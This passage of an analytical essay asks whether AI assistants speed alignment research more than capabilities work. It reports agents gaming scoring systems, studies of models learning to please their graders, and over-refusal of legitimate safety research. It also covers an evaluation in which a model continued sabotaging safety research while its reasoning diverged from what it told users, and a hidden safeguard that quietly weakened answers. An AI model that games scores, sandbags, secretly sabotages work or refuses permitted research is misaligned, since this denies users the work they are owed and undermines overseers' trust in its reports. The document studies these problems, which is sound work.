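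One critic expected training on long tasks to need very many examples to generalise, because progress in AI has depended on frequent feedback and a long research project provides little. This critic added that a capable model could distinguish original research from work that people know how to check, and behave differently on each. Hiding the difference would require withholding so much knowledge that the model might become a poor assistant.

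Even if Clymer is right, a model that weighs evidence well on any subject would also help a capabilities team, so the earlier doubts about shared skills apply here too.

### Agents that do alignment research for a score

Agents have already done very well on checkable tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weaker model stands for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. It had half a billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion, and both had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

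The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

score = (student trained on weak labels − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. In the example, these scores would correspond to student accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

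The methods transferred less reliably than the score suggests. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to checking mathematics and code, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student model's guesses before training, which were much worse there. When the team tried another top method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the method gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they didn't get a strong enough signal from the larger model, and they tried only a simple way of asking for its preferences.

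The agents also found several ways to cheat. In the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In the code task, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and whether that model tended to be right, and they ran the code to see if it worked. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others submitted both possible answers to one question, leaving the rest unchanged, and learned the correct label from which version scored higher. The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on and had predicted none of this. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

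The follow-up in August, in which agents reduced ten known failures of language models, had stronger protection against such tricks. Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed on each. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would score 0. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one benchmark from the agents.

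The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the distance, with the least progress on sycophancy and the most on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). All ten beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The models also behaved better in nearly all of the open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the failure. But the results didn't generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve.

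Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups finished with about equally good results. A separate monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most were resubmissions of the same model to get a higher score by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported method.

In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The comparison favors Sonnet 5 because it worked directly on the test used to measure the result, while Anthropic's training has to address far more than ten failures.

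These experiments show that useful alignment work can be scored. Neither team trained its agents, so the experiments don't show how reinforcement learning on that score would affect an assistant. The agents tried methods, read the results and tried again, but the weights of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 didn't change. Wen and colleagues suggest training future agents on the logs of this work.

Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow as the failures become harder. Their agents could test hundreds of methods because each took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Testing methods on a failure that appears only after an agent has worked for several days would take much longer, while capabilities researchers might still get quick feedback.

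### Would the gains stay in safety work?

The evidence described earlier on how far skills transfer is mixed. Training on logic improved models' mathematics, but extended reasoning did little for their judgement of arguments. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that more training on checkable tasks will produce good judgement on the hardest questions. Models have become good at writing, which is also a fuzzy task, but people can supervise writing fairly well, so developers could train that skill directly.

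For checkable alignment work, spillover (the gain on capabilities tasks relative to the gain on alignment tasks) is probably close to 1, though this is an inference. The successful agents ran on general-purpose models, so skills from general training evidently carried over to checkable alignment work. If they carried over because alignment and capabilities research use the same skills, training on checkable alignment work should help capabilities research too. Wen and colleagues' agents tried methods including filtering the data, combining several models and changing the formula that training minimises, all of which capabilities researchers also use.

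Auditing may be better, because knowing how to get a model to reveal a hidden loyalty is less useful in a pretraining pipeline, and the first stage of Steinhardt's plan would teach an assistant about one particular model. But an assistant trained to audit also learns to run experiments and interpret results. If the assistant makes about 70% as much progress on capabilities tasks as on alignment tasks, the training could still lower D in a model already strong at capabilities work, as in the earlier example where D fell from 0.29 to 0.12.

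Training on conceptual tasks might have the least spillover, but the grader is least reliable on them. A developer could try to limit spillover on other kinds of tasks by training on a very narrow set, such as audits of a single kind. But an assistant that learned only to find insecure code written for a certain bank would be little help with other audits. To make it good at unfamiliar alignment work, the developer would have to vary the tasks, and the more they vary, the more likely the assistant is to learn general research skills.

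A developer could test this fairly simply by training one copy of a model on audits and another on ordinary programming for the same length of time, then giving both copies new alignment and capabilities tasks. Suppose the audit copy improved by 20 points on alignment tasks and 10 on capabilities tasks, while the programming copy improved by 8 and 12. Spillover would be 0.5 for audits and 1.5 for programming. The comparison with programming matters because a developer will do some reinforcement learning anyway and needs to know whether audits are a better use of it.

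### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can change a model's goals as well as its abilities. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models learn to pursue their grader's approval. Ordinary tests can't show this, because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

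The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

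They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The pattern also appeared in morally neutral choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the models' preferences changed much less, so the training hadn't simply made them more obedient to everyone. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from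 33 to 86 percentage points.

The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. It differs from o3 in too many ways to tell which difference matters, but the finding suggests that this kind of training doesn't automatically lead models to try to please the grader.

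### Why varied training may encourage it

Reinforcement learning can spread a habit that often accompanies success, even if the habit doesn't cause it. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success rate, the share of attempts with this habit rises to 23% after one round and 61% after ten.

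Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation. In its simplest form, for a trait that offspring inherit unchanged, it is:

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and fitness / average fitness

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. An attempt's fitness is how much more common training makes it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports tests of the equation on a small artificial model whose behaviour the researchers could calculate exactly. They kept the rewards the same and varied the correlation between a trait and good actions. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation matched the changes closely.

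*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 2026) presents a broader framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to earn reward.

If a developer spends the whole training budget on one kind of audit, the model gets a lot of practice at whatever works in that audit. If the developer spreads the same budget evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, the model gets only a thousandth as much practice at a trick that works in just one of them. But working out what the grader rewards may help in all 1,000, in which case the model practises it throughout training.

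*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominate by the end. Each tenfold drop in the starting frequency requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor to get the same result. The model is a toy, though, and real tasks differ in how much thinking about the grader helps.

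This makes it harder to choose tasks. Training on varied tasks should help an assistant with unfamiliar alignment problems, but it may also increase spillover and encourage the assistant to please its grader.

### Why it matters most where graders are weak

An assistant that wants approval may do excellent work on the planted-behaviour task. If the grader has the right answer and the developer has blocked the shortcuts, the easiest way to get the reward is to find the behaviour. The same applies to making a pretraining pipeline faster, because the score comes from a timer and flattery is unlikely to improve it.

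When the assistant designs an experiment, the easiest way to earn a good rating may be to write what the rater thinks a good plan looks like. On a conceptual question, the easiest way may be to agree with the rater while sounding independent. Training also removes the mistakes raters notice and leaves the ones they miss, so ratings can keep rising while the remaining errors become harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues add that a model's mistakes may not resemble the ones human reviewers have learned to look for.

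Other research fields can often correct such mistakes later. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through a substance called the aether, and experiments eventually showed they were wrong. In alignment research, a mistaken verdict could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

Learning to please the grader is therefore likely to lower D, though this is also an inference. Suppose 95% of the changes a grader approves make a pipeline faster, but only 60% of the arguments it approves are sound. Capabilities researchers can use most of the changes after a quick test, but alignment researchers have to recheck every argument to find the unsound 40%, which may take nearly as long as doing the work themselves.

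Better graders would help. One approach splits a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make more reliably, for instance by having two AI systems debate a claim until they reach the one step they disagree on. Bowkis and colleagues think existing versions of this approach don't handle evidence like the ten related papers well, because someone still has to decide how far the pieces depend on one another. They suggest testing new methods on research that people finished after the model's training data ends, so that testers can check the model's work against answers it wasn't trained on.

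Developers can also keep some tests out of training. A model trained against a detector of scheming may learn to evade the detector. If developers instead use the detector only to decide which training methods to abandon, the model has far less opportunity to adapt to it. Chen and colleagues similarly chose methods with the secret benchmark, then ran audits that they hadn't used to make the choice. But repeated selection can still favour models that evade the detector, though more slowly, and a model that seeks approval and recognises the audit as a test will pass the audit too.

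## Can an assistant refuse capabilities work and still help with safety work?

An assistant can probably refuse a narrow set of capabilities tasks and still help with most safety work. It can't refuse all capabilities research and still do so, because alignment researchers ask for much the same code and experiments. Narrow refusals lower C only slightly, and D may even fall if they make alignment researchers distrust the assistant. Most of the evidence comes from one case, Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

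### Three ways to withhold help

A developer that wants its assistant to stop helping outsiders build pretraining pipelines could train the model to decline. An engineer would pair forbidden requests with refusals, and pair similar-looking permitted requests, such as a question about why a small model's training crashed, with real answers. After fine-tuning, the model itself determines whether to refuse each new request and can take the whole conversation into account. However, it may start refusing anything that resembles the forbidden requests, and changing the policy means training the model again.

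The developer could instead leave the model unchanged and add a classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect, during a conversation, when someone asks the model for something potentially harmful. The developer's software can then block the request or pass it to a weaker model. The developer can adjust the classifier, or remove it for some users, without changing the model. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that only Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline requests.

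A fallback model still gives the user a lot of help. Fable 5 launched with Claude Opus 4.8 as its fallback. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic programming problems, compared with 80% for Fable 5. On the Diamond version of FrontierCode, a harder coding test, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and Fable 5 scored 29.3%. Chen and colleagues also used agents running on Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures. An alignment researcher whom the classifier flags by mistake can therefore still do good work with Opus 4.8, but so can a capabilities researcher whom it flags correctly.

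The developer could also let the strong model answer but make its answer worse. The model still appears to cooperate, so the user may not notice. Fable 5 launched with this kind of safeguard.

### What Anthropic disclosed on 9 June

Fable 5 was the first model of its class that Anthropic offered to the general public. It openly passed requests to Opus 4.8 when its classifiers flagged them as being about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. But Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a paragraph in the 319-page system card described a different treatment for work on cutting-edge AI.

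*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original version of that paragraph, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The original described limits on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning development of the most advanced large language models. Its examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure (software that spreads training over many machines) and machine learning chip design. In these cases, Fable 5 would not fall back to another model, and Anthropic would not tell the user that anything had changed.

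The paragraph named three methods of weakening the answers:

- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user can't see.
- *Steering vectors* are lists of numbers that software adds to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small number of parameters, so a developer can cheaply make a weaker variant of the model and use it for certain requests.

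Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes another part of the original text, in which the company expected little change in the model's behaviour beyond its effectiveness at developing frontier language models. The company said Claude would "still respond helpfully".

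Anthropic gave several reasons. Recent models had become able to speed up their own development. The company's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would also hold back customers who ignored the terms. In the current version of the card, Anthropic adds that it worries about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. A spokesperson later said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Anthropic didn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up by optimising their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

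None of these reasons requires Anthropic to separate alignment research from capabilities research. The limits apply to a list of tasks that alignment researchers sometimes need to do. For example, the models O'Brien and colleagues pretrained for their filtering study were far too small to count as frontier models, but code for training a small model on many machines can look much like code for training a large one.

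### The objections

The paragraph angered people who often disagree about AI. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* said the policy was probably aimed at rival developers, especially in China.

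In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a longer critique on Interconnects, Lambert considered the hidden limits on AI development the damaging part. The visible filters for cybersecurity and biology seemed very sensitive and could frustrate users, but Lambert thought Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable, even if some were commercial, but had made a serious mistake in hiding the limits.

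Two other critics objected to the limits themselves. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that they would hurt people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. A model that reads brain scans isn't a frontier language model, so how many of these people the limits would hurt depends on the classifier's accuracy. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while power became more concentrated. This is a strong criticism given Anthropic's stated worry about the overall pace of AI development, because the safeguard did nothing to lower C inside the company. Howard wanted the reverse rule, under which the company with the best model may not use it for frontier AI work but everyone else may.

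The most immediate problem for alignment research was uncertainty. On the first day, one safety researcher discussed the new limits with many friends in the field. Almost none of them could tell whether their own work would trigger the limits, so they were very hesitant to use Fable 5 at all. Much of their work, such as changing how models are trained to make them safer, is close to what Anthropic had described. The limits are estimated to affect 0.03% of traffic, but that traffic is concentrated in 0.1% of organisations, so the estimate does little to reassure researchers who may work at one of them.

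### The change to visible fallback

On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguards visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." From that week, Opus 4.8 would handle flagged requests instead, and users would see this every time. Programs that use the model through Anthropic's API would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June.

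*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation for first choosing a hidden safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets past it, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Willison was pleased that the limits would become visible but would have preferred Anthropic to drop them entirely.

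Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change while it refined the classifiers. One user soon reported a fallback while analysing possible errors in the mathematics of a machine-learning preprint. The user thought the work was still high quality and wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notification.

Access to the model stopped soon after the new safeguard began. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic's launch announcement carried a suspension notice. By 2 July, the model had returned with new guardrails and limited access, according to Harvey (2026) in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*.

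### Should a safeguard ever be hidden?

The main argument for hiding that an answer has been weakened is security. An attacker who sees a notice whenever the classifier flags a request learns from every failed attempt, but learns much less if the only sign is a slightly worse answer. Critics replied that a well-funded rival would soon work out which answers were weaker, so the deception would mostly affect ordinary users. It isn't obvious that a rival could do this, because one that has never seen the model's full-strength answers to such requests has nothing to compare the weakened ones with.

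Anthropic's argument about false positives is also reasonable but incomplete. A developer that needn't worry about probing can set a high threshold and flag only the clearest cases. But a hidden false positive is worse for the person it affects. A researcher who sees a fallback notice can reword the request, use another model or complain to Anthropic, while one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may spend a week on a bad experiment. Users also can't report mistakes they don't know about, so it is harder for the developer to correct the classifier and for outsiders to notice if its scope grows.

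Alignment researchers have another reason to object to hidden safeguards, because they often study the models as well as use them as tools. Suppose a researcher tests whether Fable 5 deliberately underperforms when asked to build software for monitoring a large training run, and it does worse than expected. The model might be underperforming on purpose, it might lack the skill, or a hidden safeguard might have weakened it. The researcher can't tell which, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model underperforms deliberately.

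It is also difficult to weaken one skill without disturbing others. Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning and behave in ways that looked like distress. The version it launched with Fable 5 didn't increase the signs of distress, but the prototypes show that a developer can't simply reduce a model's skill at building pretraining pipelines, which draws on abilities that alignment researchers also need.

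For alignment research, a visible safeguard with more false positives is probably better than a hidden one with fewer. The exception would be a hidden safeguard so accurate that it almost never affected alignment researchers, but nobody outside the company could check its accuracy.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the time when it flags a request, because forbidden requests are so rare. Imagine a million requests, of which 300 are forbidden. The classifier detects 90% of the forbidden ones, and it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It will correctly flag 270 requests:

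300 × 0.9 = 270

It will also wrongly flag about 1,000:

999,700 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

So about four out of five flags are false positives. The developer can reduce them by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more forbidden requests. The table's other rows show two stricter settings with invented but plausible rates.

| Forbidden requests detected | Permitted requests wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False positives | Share of flags that are correct |
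|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 270 | 1,000 | 21% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 180 | 100 | 64% |
| 30% | 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Anthropic's original estimate of 0.03% means 300 affected requests in a million, including any false positives. A classifier with the rates in the top row would flag more than four times as many, so the hidden safeguard either was considerably more precise or missed far more of the requests it was meant to catch.

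False positives also won't be spread evenly. Suppose alignment researchers send 10,000 of the million requests, and the classifier wrongly flags 200 of them (2%) because they mention training runs and model internals. Alignment researchers would then send 1% of the requests but receive a fifth of the false positives, even though the classifier's overall false-positive rate is still 0.1%.

The problem grows when the assistant works as an agent, since one job can involve hundreds of requests. If the false positive rate is 0.1% per request and mistakes are independent, a job of 200 requests has an 18% chance of at least one false positive. At 2%, the chance is 98%. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. An agent looking for a hidden goal in a model might open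 a folder of distributed training code and trigger the safeguard, even though the researcher never mentioned the code. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so one early mistake can affect much of a long job. If the user does switch back, the same material may trigger another fallback.

The number of false positives worth accepting depends on how much harm a missed request could do. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but thought that misusing such a model in biology could be catastrophic. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring dual-use work such as virology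 and toxicology. A developer can therefore narrow a visible safeguard substantially within two months.

The argument for broad blocking is weaker for AI research than for biology. One answer about a pathogen could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe, while one answer about a pretraining pipeline usually saves a rival some time. Missing a few AI research requests matters less, so a developer can set a higher threshold for blocking. A classifier that caught only part of a large project would still serve its purpose, which is to slow the project down.

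People can evade even a precise refusal rule by splitting a forbidden job into harmless-looking requests or disguising its purpose. The users most determined to build a competing model are the most likely to try this, while an alignment researcher with nothing to hide will describe the work plainly and may get flagged for it.

### Later versions and the missing exemption

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, handles frontier development much as the revised Fable 5 does. Anthropic's help page covers both models and describes the restricted work as a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and the development of kernels (low-level programs that run on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. The page doesn't mention pretraining pipelines, but the system card for Fable 5 still does, so Anthropic may still restrict work on them.

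Software developers see a refusal category named "frontier_llm". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* defines it as covering requests that could help develop competing AI models, and warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. The definition doesn't mention the overall pace of AI progress. A rival company's alignment team may therefore fall under it when asking for help to make the company's next model safer.

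Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks under this category, even when the model has produced no output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It doesn't do this for cybersecurity. The company justifies the difference by saying that, as of September 2026, it measured few false positives for frontier development, biology and the extraction of Claude's reasoning. That is encouraging, but Anthropic publishes no figure, and a small number of false positives overall could still include a large share of alignment researchers' requests. In the example above, their requests produced only 200 false positives in a million requests.

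It is unclear whether Fable 5.2 works the same way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which Anthropic published with the release on 9 November, described the difference between Fable and Mythos as a matter of cybersecurity and biology safeguards. The late November version of the API guide lists Fable 5 and 5.1, but not Fable 5.2, among the models whose classifiers can decline requests.

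AI safety researchers don't appear to have an exemption. Anthropic lets vetted people and organisations apply for looser safeguards in the life sciences and cybersecurity, but its guides list no such programme for research on AI. A safety researcher whose work keeps triggering the safeguard can send feedback, like any other user. The cybersecurity programme might help some safety researchers, such as those who study whether an agent can hide malicious code from a monitor.

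Anthropic could create a similar programme for alignment research, but it would be harder to run. A hospital that applies for help with drug discovery is unlikely to be building weapons, whereas many organisations that do alignment research also develop frontier models, sometimes with the same people and code. Approving a whole organisation would let its capabilities teams use the exemption. Approving individual projects would be more precise but slower, and might exclude independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. Even a small programme for groups that never train frontier models would let some alignment researchers get help they would otherwise be refused, without helping the rivals Anthropic is worried about.

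### Refusals of safety research

Models also refuse to help with safety research when no classifier is involved. Alignment researchers often need a model to do something that looks bad out of context, such as writing a deceptive message or planting a flaw in another model. A model that has learned to decline harmful requests may not recognise that these requests are different.

*Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* reports an early test of four models from 2024 and 2025 with 100 prompts, each run three times. The task was a harmless one that the experimenter needed done for a safety dataset. Given a dangerous request and its context, the model had to rewrite the request as a safe one of the same length and technical level. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave incomplete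 or poor answers, while the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task.

The phrase may have drawn the models' attention to the danger, or resembled an excuse people use to get forbidden answers. The test was small and its models are long out of date, so it is weak evidence about today's assistants. But it does show that stating a good purpose doesn't necessarily help, which is a problem for any design that relies on the model to distinguish alignment research from other work by asking what the work is for.

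The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested newer models in a more relevant setting. It had the models act as AI research agents inside a company and checked whether they would help with safety research. The results are in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a partial refusal, the model helps with only part of the task.

| Model | Partial refusals of safety research | Continued sabotage of safety research |
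|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.1% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.5% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14.6% | 2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 7.2% | 14% |

Partial refusals have become less common, and Mythos 5 never refused completely. Since Mythos 5 doesn't have Fable 5's classifiers, its partial refusals presumably come from what it learned in training. A 7.2% rate is still high for an agent that handles hundreds of tasks, but the researcher can usually see that something is missing and try again.

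The last column comes from a separate test, in which the evaluators placed the model partway through a job where it had apparently already begun to sabotage the research, and checked whether it would continue. Mythos 5 continued far more often than the other models. In 69% of the cases where it continued and the earlier steps included reasoning, its reasoning didn't match what it told the user. None of this happened when the model started the job itself, and a model in real use may never get into such a situation. The evaluators also warned that all the models could distinguish these tests from real use when asked to.

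A developer who wants to help alignment research should measure both refusals and quiet sabotage. Judged only by its refusals, Mythos 5 would seem to be the best assistant for safety research, but quiet sabotage does more damage than an open refusal, for the same reason that a hidden safeguard does more damage than a visible one. The developer shouldn't count a falling refusal rate as progress if the work becomes less reliable.

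Anthropic ran its own test with single requests for help with code that had a clear use in safety research. Mythos 5 had the lowest refusal rate the company had measured, and Fable 5's rate was slightly higher but still below those of all the older models. This suggests that Fable 5's safeguards interfere little with ordinary, clearly labelled safety work. But single requests are an easier case than long agentic jobs, in which the model reads many files that may look suspicious. Anthropic also replaced the hidden safeguard two days after publishing the card. It expected the new one to produce more false positives, but its list of changes doesn't mention repeating the test.

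Other safeguards may affect alignment researchers more than the one on frontier development does. Researchers who study AI control need examples of sabotaged code, and those who test for dangerous capabilities need questions about hacking and pathogens. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates for offensive cybersecurity. It reported in September that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but would still block some harmless work.

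### What refusal does to the differential

The effect of refusals on D depends mostly on what the refused user does next. In the earlier example, S is 1.6 and C is 2.5, so D is 0.64. Suppose the classifier never makes a mistake and the developer blocks a fifth of capabilities researchers' work, measured by how long it would take them without an assistant. If the researchers then do that fifth unaided, C falls to 1.9 and D rises to 0.83.

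But if the blocked requests go to a weaker model that would speed up capabilities research by a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.5, C falls only to 2.43 and D rises only to 0.66. The result is much the same if the developer refuses the requests and the researchers use another company's model of that strength. Refusing therefore has a large effect only when researchers have no good substitute, which would require several developers to restrict the same work.

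False positives do little damage in this example. If 5% of alignment researchers' work is mistakenly sent to a weaker model that speeds it up by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.6, D stays at about 0.66. Distrust does more damage. If alignment researchers avoid the strong model because they can't tell when it is limiting its help, S falls to 1.5 and D falls to 0.62, below its value before the developer restricted anything.

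## What can developers achieve through rules for their own use?

Rules for internal use could slow the capabilities research that refusals don't affect, and give safety researchers more time with the best models. So far, developers have achieved little of this. Anthropic has made the clearest commitment, which is to wait two weeks before using a new model to help with capabilities research. One published estimate is that this wait would delay superintelligence by about a month.

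### Why internal use matters

A developer's own staff get its strongest models first and use them to build the next ones. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems. Staff may also work without the safeguards that customers encounter. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warns that models inside the companies haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off during tests in which their models broke into other companies' systems.

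Limits on outside customers therefore change who does capabilities research more than how much gets done. Suppose three companies with equally good models do 90% of frontier capabilities research. If each stops outsiders from using its model for such work, those three continue at the same pace and only the other 10% slows down. Even when one company's model is so far ahead that its rivals have no good substitute, that company can still use it for capabilities research.

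A company making rules for its own use also has the advantage of knowing which team each employee works on, whereas a classifier can only infer a stranger's purpose from the text of a request.

### Should the leader bar only itself?

Jeremy Howard proposed reversing the Fable 5 limits so that only the company with the top-ranked model would be barred from using it for frontier AI work. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes his reasoning: "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance." The rule would stop a leading company from using each model to extend its lead, and it would widen access to the best model.

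But the frontier could still advance. Suppose company A's model scores 100 on some test and company B's scores 95. B uses A's model to build one that scores 105. B is now the leader and has to stop, but A can use B's model to reach 110 without either company breaking the rule. A leader could also continue with its own previous model, or a rival's, which may be only slightly worse.

Howard's rule would also take away a careful leader's chance to use its lead to work on safety, and would give its model to rivals who may be less careful. A company could also escape the rule by keeping its best model out of the rankings.

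*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) describes a more workable idea from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A company could use a new model to build its successor only after a waiting period that starts with the model's public release. Patel accepts that a public release is risky, since users may get around the safeguards. But he argues that using the model to build its successor is riskier, so a company that is afraid to release a model shouldn't use it for that purpose.

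This version needs no ranking and applies to everyone. However, a company could comply by releasing a version that refuses frontier AI work, as Fable 5 does, while its own staff use the model without that limit. The rule might also push a company to release a model it would otherwise have kept internal for safety research.

### A fixed share for safety

The simplest rule reserves part of a company's computing power for safety research. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the team assigned to this work. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had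 repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that the team's computing budget never came close to 20%.

The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because "to date" fixed the amount while the company kept buying processors. If its computing power had tripled every year, the promised amount would have equalled only about 2% of the total after two years, even if the team had received it all at once. A useful rule would reserve a share of the computing power the company uses each month.

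Today such a rule would also have to cover AI labour. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent work for every human workday covers its whole research organisation, so it doesn't show how much of that work goes to safety. A company could sort its agents' hours into safety, capabilities and dual-use work, and record which model did them, since an hour of an older model's work is worth less. This should be easier than tracking people's time, because agents leave logs.

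Anthropic has published something closer to a split for its staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company moved dozens of technical staff in recent months from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Without the size of the teams, the share of staff can't be calculated from these numbers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is vaguer in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that began the company's campaign for a slower pace. He writes that the company has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks and to informing the public about them, which would be hard for an auditor to verify.

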